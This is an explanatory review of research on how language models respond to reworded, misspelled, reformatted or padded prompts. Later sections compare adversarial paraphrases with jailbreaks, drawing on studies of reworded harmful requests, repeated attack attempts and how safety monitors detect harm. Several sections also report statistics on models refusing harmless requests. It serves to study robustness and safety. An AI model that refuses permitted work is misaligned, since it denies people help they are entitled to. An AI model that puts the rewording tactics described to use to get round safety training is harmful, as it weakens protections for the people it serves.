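Chance explains most of these figures. If each model's worst wording were a random pick from eleven, three models would have the same worst wording for about 0.8% of requests (1/11 × 1/11), and two models would for about 9%. With 100 requests, 2% is hard to distinguish from 0.8%. The Gemma figure is higher mainly because there are only two Gemma models.

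Cao and colleagues also compared the full rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when all the rankings are identical. They call values from 0.1 to 0.3 weak, up to 0.5 moderate, and above that strong. But W depends on the number of models. For k random rankings it averages 1/k, so two models that have nothing in common will average 0.5. The average correlation between pairs of models is easier to compare:

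average correlation = (kW − 1) / (k − 1).

| Models | W | W from chance | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |
| Three Llama models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| 7B models of Llama, Gemma and Mistral | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |

The Gemma models agree no more than unrelated models of similar size do, even though they seem to agree the most. Agreement is weak in every group, but slightly better than chance.

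The models also differed in which requests they were sensitive to. Cao and colleagues called a request sensitive for a model if the gap between the model's best and worst scores on it exceeded a threshold, such as 0.5. On average across pairs of the seven models, fewer than 20% of the requests sensitive for either model were sensitive for both.

Cao and colleagues conclude that bad wordings are specific to each model. That may be right, but random variation in the responses or in the judge's scores would also produce low agreement between models and make the worst wording impossible to predict. Repeated runs on the same model could settle this. If the same wording does badly again, the weakness is specific to that model, but if the worst wording changes between runs, it was largely determined by chance.

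### Scale and step-by-step reasoning

In Cao and colleagues' 2024 data, larger models scored better on average but were no steadier. For example, the 2B Gemma model's worst score was 29% of its average, and the 7B model's was 28%.

Newer results on questions with definite answers are more encouraging. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer directly or reason at length first. The table gives the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings, first without reasoning and then with it:

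| Questions | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 17.7% / 12.5% | 5.7% / 3.8% | 4.8% / 2.8% | 4.1% / 3.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 23.3% / 11.5% | 7.3% / 3.0% | 8.4% / 2.2% | 6.2% / 2.1% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 21.9% / 20.0% | 19.0% / 10.9% | 15.7% / 8.0% | 13.7% / 9.5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 9.1% / 28.4% | 20.3% / 18.8% | 16.3% / 20.2% | 15.0% / 20.5% |

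On the first three sets, results were generally steadier with larger models and with reasoning. On GSM8K without reasoning, the share of initially correct answers that turned wrong fell from 16.0% for the smallest model to 3.2% for the largest, so the gain from size isn't only due to larger models having fewer wrong answers to change.

SimpleQA is the exception, but it provides little evidence about flips. Qwen3 got at most 5% of these questions right at any size, so most of the instability must be between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. Without reasoning, the smallest model looks steady because it declined 90% of the questions.

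The two figures in each cell also come from somewhat different sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, for instance, Faghih and colleagues report results for the 32B model on 388 questions without reasoning and 275 with it. If the missing questions were harder, the benefit of reasoning is smaller than it looks.

Even the best of these models failed under some wordings. With reasoning, the 32B model got 95.4% of the original GSM8K problems right, but only 71.1% right under every wording. On MATH-500, the figures were 100% and 93.6%.

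*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) finds that larger models' outputs generally change less when the input changes, though their exact-match scores can fluctuate more. It suggests that larger models have a wider gap between the probability of the right answer and the probabilities of wrong ones, so a rewording has to shift these probabilities further to change the answer.

Outside question answering, the benefits of larger models and reasoning are less clear. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, which tests models that score progress on a task from images, found that larger versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 tended to be more sensitive to how the instruction was worded. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to wording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

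*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had three recent open models rate texts at different levels of reasoning, and changed the rating scale instead of rewording a question. On average, more reasoning made the models only slightly less sensitive to changes in the scale. For Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that moved to a different category when the scale's range changed rose from 19.1% at the lowest level of reasoning to 22.0% at the highest. Reasoning may help most where a model can check its work, as in mathematics, and less where it has to make a judgment or recall a fact.

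## How do paraphrases differ from typos, formatting changes and distracting text?

Software can easily spot a typo, and typos rarely change what a question means. A paraphrase can easily change the meaning, and a filter can't pick it out because it reads like any other question. The table sorts prompt perturbations by what they change, using the example question "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?" with the options (A) iron, (B) mercury and (C) tin.

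| What changes | Example | Meaning kept? | Could a filter notice? | Do ordinary users do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | "Whcih metal is liqiud at room temprature?" | Usually | Yes, with a spellchecker | Often |
| Words | "Which metal liquid room temperature?" | Unless a missing word matters | Often, from the grammar | Often, as in web searches |
| Layout | The question split over two lines, in quotation marks | Yes | Yes | Often, by pasting |
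| Order of options | (A) tin, (B) iron, (C) mercury | Yes, but the correct letter changes | No | Rarely |
| Task instructions | "Pick the correct option" becomes "Select the right answer" | Usually | No | Often |
| Wording of the question | "What metal is a liquid when kept at room temperature?" | Only if the rewording is accurate | No | Constantly |
| Added text | "Bromine, a non-metal, is liquid at room temperature", placed before the question | If it doesn't contradict the answer | Only if it is off topic | Often, with pasted documents |

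The last two columns are judgements, not measurements. Tran (2026) makes similar judgements in *perturber*, marking which of 68 catalogued perturbations a real user could produce. Some of his choices are debatable. For example, he marks the swapping of letters for identical-looking ones from another alphabet, which few people would do by accident.

Tran also had a language model judge whether the edits kept the meaning. It approved all the layout changes but only 74% of the word-level ones, though the test used just six texts. One approval looks wrong, because the edit turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", which "Paris" can hardly answer.

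Even tiny edits can change a model's answer. In Tran's tests on 1,172 science questions from ARC, realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and doubled spaces lowered it by 0.3. Asked which option was not a form of precipitation, one model correctly chose wind, but it chose snow when "Which of the following" became "Which off the following". Swaps of this kind changed around fifty answers per model, although the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Tran scored the models by ranking the options, a method that Hua and colleagues found can exaggerate sensitivity to prompt changes.

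### Layout, order and instructions

Formatting changes have produced some of the largest recorded swings in accuracy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which changing spacing, separators and capital letters moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. It also cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which found that no format was always best and that GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. These are extreme cases, so they don't show how much a typical formatting change affects accuracy.

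Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared seven kinds of change on models from four families. For each question they measured consistency, the share of prompt variants on which the model gave its most common answer:

| Change | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Labels of options | 82.7% | 77.1% |
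| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Rewording of the instruction | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Near-synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 94.3% | 92.8% |

The figures for option order may be too low. Kamal and colleagues describe converting relabelled answers back to the original options, but they don't describe doing so for reordered ones. If they compared only the letters, a model that picked "mercury" every time would look inconsistent because mercury had moved from B to C. The effect of option order is well established, however. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) cites several studies in which the order and labels of the options affected scores and rankings.

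Changing the content of the answer options is a different test. *LANTERN* (2026) replaced the correct option with "None of these", which lowered accuracy more than any other change it tested. This replacement changes which answer is correct, so a model that sticks with a familiar-looking option shows something closer to overstability.

Paraphrasing the task instructions can also change how models rank against each other, as it did in an earlier evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks described in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

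### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these changes on recent models. Their benchmark, Brittlebench, applies 15 perturbations in four groups:

- word-level changes: typos, missing function words such as "of", extra spaces between words, spaces around punctuation, merged words and split words
- padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt
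- added context: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewrite, all by GPT-4o.

They tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. The table gives each model's loss in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks, under the most damaging perturbation in each group:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
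|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | gain |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | gain |

The two Llama 3.1 models improved by 1.8 to 3.2 points under all three kinds of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

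These results don't show that typos are inherently worse than paraphrases. The default setting gave every word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make, and Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as they added more. Tran's more realistic typos lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, though on a different selection of models and questions. The word-level column also reports the worst of six perturbations, while the others report the worst of three. If we average within each group instead, the losses are almost the same for GPT-5 (5.5 points from word-level changes and 5.0 from paraphrases) but not for Claude Opus 4.5 (3.2 and 0.1).

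GPT-5's results are also odd because every change except padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. Even putting spaces around punctuation did so, though it lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and something about those runs may have lowered its scores regardless of the edit.

Some of the largest drops in score probably come from answers the scoring program couldn't read, rather than from wrong answers. The program accepted only an option letter inside a special tag. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.9% with quotation marks around the prompt, and 10.7% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Guessing would score higher, so many of its responses must have lacked a readable answer. A user might still have found the right answer in some of them.

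A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though one swap between neighbours is enough to count. Spearman's coefficient measures how much the order changed. In a list of six, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.94. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the average coefficient was 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.82 for typos, but only 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks.

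Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If pᵢ is the share of perturbations under which the model gets question i right, then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from answers changing between versions of the same question. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right half the time. The second part is then 0.025 of a total of 0.1275, or about 20%. In the experiment it was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate the effect of an edit from ordinary randomness in the model's answers. A harsher set of edits would also raise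 these shares.

Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. On three of the most damaging word-level changes, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

### Why split words ruined code

Scores fell most on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks graded by running the model's code. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%.

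The models could still program, but they copied the damage in the prompts into their code. One response should have returned "number - int(number)", but the model wrote "numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The logic is right, but the stray spaces stop the code from running, so it fails the test.

HumanEval's prompts contain code as well as English, so it is hard to argue that the edits are harmless. A person reads "numbe r" as "number", but in Python a space inside a name is an error. The models' output arguably matched a prompt that no longer made sense as code. The result is a useful warning for people who paste damaged code into a model, but it provides little evidence about how well models understand split words in ordinary questions.

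### Distracting text

Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment left the question alone and added a misleading sentence to the end of the passage. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their method worked like this:

1. A program changed key words in the question, turning "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign".
2. It chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
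3. It combined them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

The researchers then used whichever approved sentence lowered the model's score the most. The average F1 of sixteen systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. A randomly chosen approved sentence, picked without running the model, still lowered the average to 46.6%. People's F1 fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% with the random sentence.

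Jia and Liang call this overstability because the models treated a sentence about NBC and foreign distribution as if it answered a question about ABC and domestic distribution. In 96.6% of the failures they examined in four systems, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. This can look like oversensitivity, because the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. A failed paraphrase is the opposite mistake, since the model treats two wordings of the same question as if they had different meanings.

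The two mistakes can share a cause, though. The word matching behind Gan and Ng's Doctor Who example would also lead a model to a distractor that repeats the question's words. Of the questions that one system still answered correctly under the attack, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong.

Newer models still lose accuracy to distracting text, but the amount varies enormously. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added either a random document or a misleading passage that a language model had written for the question. The table gives accuracy on MultihopRAG, whose questions require facts from several documents:

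| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 41.0% | 63.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% |

Misleading passages lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by about 50 points on a second dataset of this kind, but by less than two on SealQA, another dataset in the same category. The largest losses should be interpreted with some caution because a misleading passage may contradict the correct answer. Lee and colleagues filtered out passages that would help a model, but that is a different problem. A model that relies on a contradictory passage makes a more defensible mistake than Jia and Liang's systems did.

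Distracting text affects some 2026 models less. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems and found that accuracy fell less for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 than for the other models. Adding 600 tokens of unimportant text instead hardly changed Qwen3-32B's accuracy, so the rules caused the decline, not the extra length. Neither experiment repeats the 2017 test, so the size of the improvement since then is unknown.

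Added text can also contain instructions meant to take control of the model. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, calls these "input sequence variations" and studies them together with hidden backdoors and attacks on AI agents. His results therefore concern deliberate attacks, not typos or rewordings.

### Does robustness to one change predict robustness to another?

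Mostly not, on the evidence so far. In Romanou and colleagues' table, GPT-5 lost the least from padding and the most from paraphrases, while Llama-3.1-8B lost the most from padding and improved under paraphrases. Ranking all eight models by their losses gives these Spearman coefficients:

- word-level changes and paraphrases: 0.38
- word-level changes and padding: 0.29
- padding and paraphrases: −0.48

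With only eight models, a coefficient must reach about 0.74 in either direction to be clearly different from chance. These figures rule out a very close relationship, but not a moderate one.

Kamal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Their statistical analysis found that models differed strongly in which changes affected them, and they describe robustness as "not a single model trait". Robustness may still be partly general, since their Qwen model was steadier than the others overall. *LANTERN* found that robustness depended on the dataset as well as the model, with no clear link to model size.

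Robustness may not even carry over between two versions of the same change. Jia and Liang retrained one system on passages with a distracting sentence added at the end, and its F1 on their original test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the distracting sentence to the start and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2%, compared with 34.3% without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

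## How does an adversarial paraphrase compare with a jailbreak?

Adversarial paraphrases and jailbreaks are both found by searching for an input that makes a model respond wrongly. The two searches differ in what counts as a wrong response and in how much the searcher may change the input.

If f is the model and x the original question, which the model answered correctly, a paraphrase test looks for an x′ such that

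SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x′) is incorrect.

A jailbreak starts from a forbidden aim g, such as instructions for a crime, and looks for any x′ such that

f(x′) provides g.

The second search has no equivalence condition, so the attacker may add text, hide the request or change anything else. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give a general expression for the worst case that covers both searches:

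worst-case loss = max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y).

Here y is the right response, L measures how far the model's response falls short of it, and T is the set of changes to the input that don't change the right response. In a paraphrase test, y is the correct answer and T contains only faithful rewordings. In a jailbreak, y is a refusal and T contains every change after which the model should still refuse. A developer can check whether a given change belongs in that set, but can't search the whole set in advance.

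Jailbreaks have one constraint. If an attacker alters a request so much that answering it would do no harm, the answer doesn't count as a successful jailbreak. Similarly, a changed answer doesn't count as a flip if the paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

| | Adversarial paraphrase | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong answer to a permitted question | Output that safety training or safeguards should prevent |
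| Constraint | The meaning and the correct answer stay the same | None on the wording, but the output must still be forbidden |
| Who does it | Researchers on purpose, ordinary users by accident | Attackers, and testers who imitate them |
| What counts as success | A flip | The model supplies the forbidden output |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the person who asked and anyone relying on the answer | Often someone else, such as the victim of a fraud |

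### Harmful requests that are only reworded

Searches for adversarial paraphrases and for jailbreaks overlap when someone rewords a harmful request without changing its meaning. The correct response to both versions is a refusal. If the model refuses the original but complies with the reworded version, the reworded version is both a jailbreak and an adversarial paraphrase, and the failure is a case of oversensitivity.

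Research from 2024, cited in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), found that refusal training did not carry over to prompts with a simple grammatical change. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, found the same for naturally phrased questions.

Some later models resist light rewording better, but not completely. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 370 harmful requests, each in its original wording and four other versions, including a paraphrase and a translation. They used a language model from a company with no models in the test to judge whether each response usefully helped with the harmful aim.

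None of the four kinds of rewording made every model more likely to comply. Zhou and colleagues compared each kind with the original wording on each model, which gave 20 comparisons. Only six showed a statistically clear difference, and in most of those the rewording made the model safer. But different requests got through under different wordings, so the share that got through under at least one was much higher than the share that got through originally:

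| Model | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe, at least one of five | Harmless requests newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

The last column comes from a parallel test with 250 harmless requests. It gives the share that a model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other wording.

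Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each harmful request five times in its original wording, with random sampling switched off. Neither model produced any newly unsafe responses, even though 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in their exact words. For these two models, the extra failures therefore came from the rewording and not from chance. The researchers report no such check for the harmless requests.

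Some rewordings may have removed the harmful intent. The judge classified 92% to 94% of the rewordings in each of three categories as keeping the original intent, but only 82% in the fourth. When Zhou and colleagues excluded the rewordings that failed this check, Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the figures for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 didn't change. However, the same judge rated both the intent and the responses, so one error could affect both ratings.

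### Refusing harmless questions

Suppose a model rightly refuses "How do I kill my neighbour?" and then also refuses "How do I kill a frozen program?" The meaning has changed from harmful to harmless but the output has stayed the same, so this over-refusal is overstability. The same refusal is also oversensitivity if the model would have answered "How do I close a frozen program?" A test detects overstability when it compares the refused question with a harmful one in similar words, and oversensitivity when it compares it with a harmless one in calmer words.

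Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much single words contribute to refusals. They took harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight small and mid-sized open models, including several versions of Qwen3.5. Replacing a word that didn't matter to the refusal changed the rate by at most two points. They sampled ten responses to every prompt, so ordinary variation between responses is unlikely to explain the difference.

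In a second test, on one of these models, Zhang and colleagues added a single alarming word, such as a slur, to the end of harmless requests that the model almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than when they added a neutral word of the same length. This result is harder to classify because, in nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, and a person might also wonder what it was doing there. The synonym test is better evidence that models refuse because of vocabulary, since the request stayed the same.

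Models vary widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models, none of them among the leading models of 2026. On a set of harmless requests that look risky, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7% for Airavata, a model developed for India. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to help someone plan a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. A second set pairs safe questions with unsafe ones of similar structure, so it comes closer to testing overstability directly. Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of the safe questions in that set, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4%.

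In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 borderline requests and had 10,724 prompts after filtering. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of them, compared with 8.2% for o3, 4.7% for Qwen 3 8B and 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

These rates are approximate. Anonto and colleagues accepted a rewording if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60. At that same threshold, the alarm Frias audited missed every harmful change. Anonto and colleagues also deliberately kept prompts that automatic safety checks had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, so some of the refusals may have been justified. They identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "can't" and "sorry", which can also occur in a helpful reply.

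To measure inconsistency, they scored how differently a model processed each refused prompt and the five most similar prompts it had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold for severe confusion, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. That gap is hard to interpret because the score rises as the prompts become less alike. Refusing one prompt and accepting a nearly identical one would be the clearest inconsistency, but that pair would get a low score.

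### Why repeated attempts matter more to attackers

An attacker can try again after each refusal and needs to succeed only once. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and a 95% chance in 59. If a developer cuts the chance per attempt to 1%, the attacker has only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but still has a 95% chance in 299.

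Someone with an ordinary question usually asks it once, so a 5% chance of a wrong answer doesn't grow with repeated attempts. They often can't tell that the answer is wrong, so they have no reason to reword the question. An attacker can see immediately whether the model refused, but can't always tell whether the forbidden information is accurate.

An attacker's prospects therefore depend on worst-case performance, not on the average that an ordinary user meets. If a refusal scores 1 and compliance scores 0, then over the same n attempts

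attack success rate = 1 − worst-case performance.

An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Zhou and colleagues calculated that five independent tries, at the rates they measured, would have produced an unsafe response to between 26% and 58% of requests, depending on the model. The actual range was 12% to 28%. A model that refused a request in one wording was likely to refuse it in the others too.

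Suppose, as an extreme case, that one harmful request in ten has a 50% chance of getting through on each attempt, and the other nine never get through, however many times the attacker tries. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but twenty attempts at each request will succeed for only about 10% of requests, not the 64% expected if every request had a 5% chance.

The results from the five fixed wordings also understate what a determined attacker can do. Zhou and colleagues switched off random sampling and did not search for damaging wordings. They contrast their results with earlier research that reached high success rates by trying hundreds of variations of each prompt with sampling on.

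### One cause or two?

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is mismatched generalisation. Safety training doesn't extend to all the inputs that a model learned to handle in its earlier, much broader training, so the model can understand a request that its refusals don't cover. The other is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict.

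Researchers who emphasise mismatched generalisation can treat jailbreaks as another robustness failure, much like when a model changes its answer because of unfamiliar phrasing. But competing objectives have no obvious counterpart in an ordinary factual question, where the helpful answer and the correct answer are the same. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in the input as a separate category from competing objectives.

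If adversarial paraphrases and jailbreaks work for the same reason, models that resist one should tend to resist the other. Improving a model's refusals should make it worse at something else if refusing conflicts with being helpful.

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models for both wrong answers and jailbreaks. They have since extended the study to GPT-4o and Qwen3. In one test of wrong answers, the models classified texts after the researchers altered the instructions or the texts. Some changes were rewordings, such as replacing "happy" with "jovial", but others added random characters or irrelevant sentences, so the results don't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. In another test, the models chose between a correct answer and a plausible false one. For jailbreaks, the researchers ran three automated attack methods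 and recorded how often each model refused.

The table averages the refusal rates over the three attack methods, and shows how often each GPT model chose the correct answer to a question, where guessing would score 50%:

| Version | Refused under attack | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 22.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 43.7% | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 25.6% | 68.5% |
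| GPT-4, June 2023 | 44.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 52.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 66.8% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 49.7% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 17.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 31.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 37.5% | 80.8% |

Across all ten versions, resistance to jailbreaks and accuracy are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1), but the pattern differs between models. The GPT-3.5 results look like a trade-off. The November 2023 version resisted jailbreaks best and chose the correct answer least often, and Liu and colleagues suggest that new safety systems may have damaged its performance on other tasks. Within both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the versions that refused more often under attack also chose the correct answer more often.

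A scoring problem may also explain some of GPT-3.5's apparent trade-off. When the researchers asked the November version to label unaltered sentences as positive or negative, its accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the versions before and after it. Guessing would have scored about 50%. Liu and colleagues found that this version often ignored the required answer format, so many of its errors may have been answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

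The open models showed no consistent pattern either. Newer versions of the smallest Qwen model resisted jailbreaks better, but in two of three tests the newest one did worst at telling correct answers from false ones. Larger Llama models were often easier to jailbreak than smaller ones.

Comparisons between versions can't isolate the effect of safety training, because a company changes many things at once. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate under the three attacks rose from between 14% and 17% to between 44% and 91%. Its accuracy on the classification tests, without worked examples in the prompt, changed as follows:

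| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 83.8% | 52.2% |
| Entailment, three options | 57.7% | 38.3% |
| Duplicate questions | 52.4% | 38.2% |
| Entailment, two options | 1.9% | 17.2% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 5.3% | 16.8% |

Accuracy fell on three tests and rose on two. Liu and colleagues list the last test in their text as one where accuracy fell, but their figures show an improvement. The large falls are the most direct evidence in the study that safety training can harm other abilities. They don't show that conflicting aims were responsible, because training on 20,000 examples of anything else might also have disrupted the model's short answers. The scores of 1.9% and 5.3% on two-option tests again suggest trouble with the answer format. Training a second copy on the same number of harmless examples would show how much of the loss came from the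 safety content.

Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03), whereas a general trade-off would produce a negative correlation. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely made either mistake, while Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of harmful ones. With only 21 models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. Better training may also reduce both mistakes, which would hide a trade-off within each model. Even so, developers can sometimes reduce one mistake without increasing the other. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports fewer refusals of harmless requests with no consistent rise in harmful compliance, including under jailbreaks.

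Zhou and colleagues' results give some support to a common cause, since rewording made models both answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, at broadly similar rates. But if a single trait caused both failures, the models with the most new failures of one kind should also have had the most of the other, and DeepSeek-V3 had the most newly refused harmless requests but the second fewest newly unsafe responses. Five models are too few to settle the question, and the harmful and harmless requests covered different topics.

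Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning helps with both problems, using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In the arithmetic tests, the attacker could write almost anything in a marked passage that the models had to ignore, and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42. These attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases hardly ever. With forbidden requests, extra reasoning didn't reliably help, because the attackers kept finding wordings that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules.

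Longer reasoning also helped the models obey unambiguous safety rules, but it failed on requests where even human reviewers often disagreed about whether a response was harmful. The results therefore divide by how clear the rules are, rather than between two separate problems. Unclear rules are a third explanation for some jailbreaks, and they resemble the ambiguous questions that produce false flips.

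*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) follows up this work and proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input is closer to the model's training data. This fits mismatched generalisation better than competing objectives, since the benefit depends on how familiar the input is.

Evidence from inside the models suggests that jailbreaks work in different ways. According to research described in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. When an attacker surrounds a request with other text, the refusal signal often weakens while the harmfulness signal stays high. The model has in some sense registered the harm but complies anyway, as competing objectives would predict. Persuasive rewording can lower the harmfulness signal itself, which is closer to a flip, where the model responds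 to a familiar question as if it were a different one. An adversarial paraphrase is therefore more likely to share a cause with a jailbreak that only rewords a harmful request than with one that adds competing instructions.

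## What makes answers steadier across wordings?

Training a model on reworded questions paired with correct answers has usually made its answers steadier with little loss of ordinary accuracy, at least for the kinds of rewording used in training. Training that only rewards consistent answers across wordings is riskier, because the answers can be consistently wrong. A system can also combine a model's predictions for several wordings without retraining it. This protects against one bad wording but takes several times as much computing.

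### Retraining on reworded questions

After finding the rules that broke their models, Ribeiro and colleagues used the same rules to repair them. They took the rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted, which left four for questions about photographs and 16 for film reviews. They applied these rules to the training data, added the results to the original examples and retrained the models. To see whether the weaknesses had gone, they applied the rules again to separate examples that the models got right. The table gives error rates before and after retraining:

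| Task | Ordinary examples | Reworded examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | 44.4% / 45.7% | 12.6% / 1.4% |
| Film reviews | 22.1% / 21.3% | 12.6% / 3.4% |

The small changes on ordinary examples were no bigger than those from retraining with a different random starting point. But the test used the same rewording rules as the training. The result shows that a model can learn to treat "colour" like "color", which is useful to a developer with a known bug, but not that it would cope with a rewording none of the rules could produce, such as "What is the blue van's location?"

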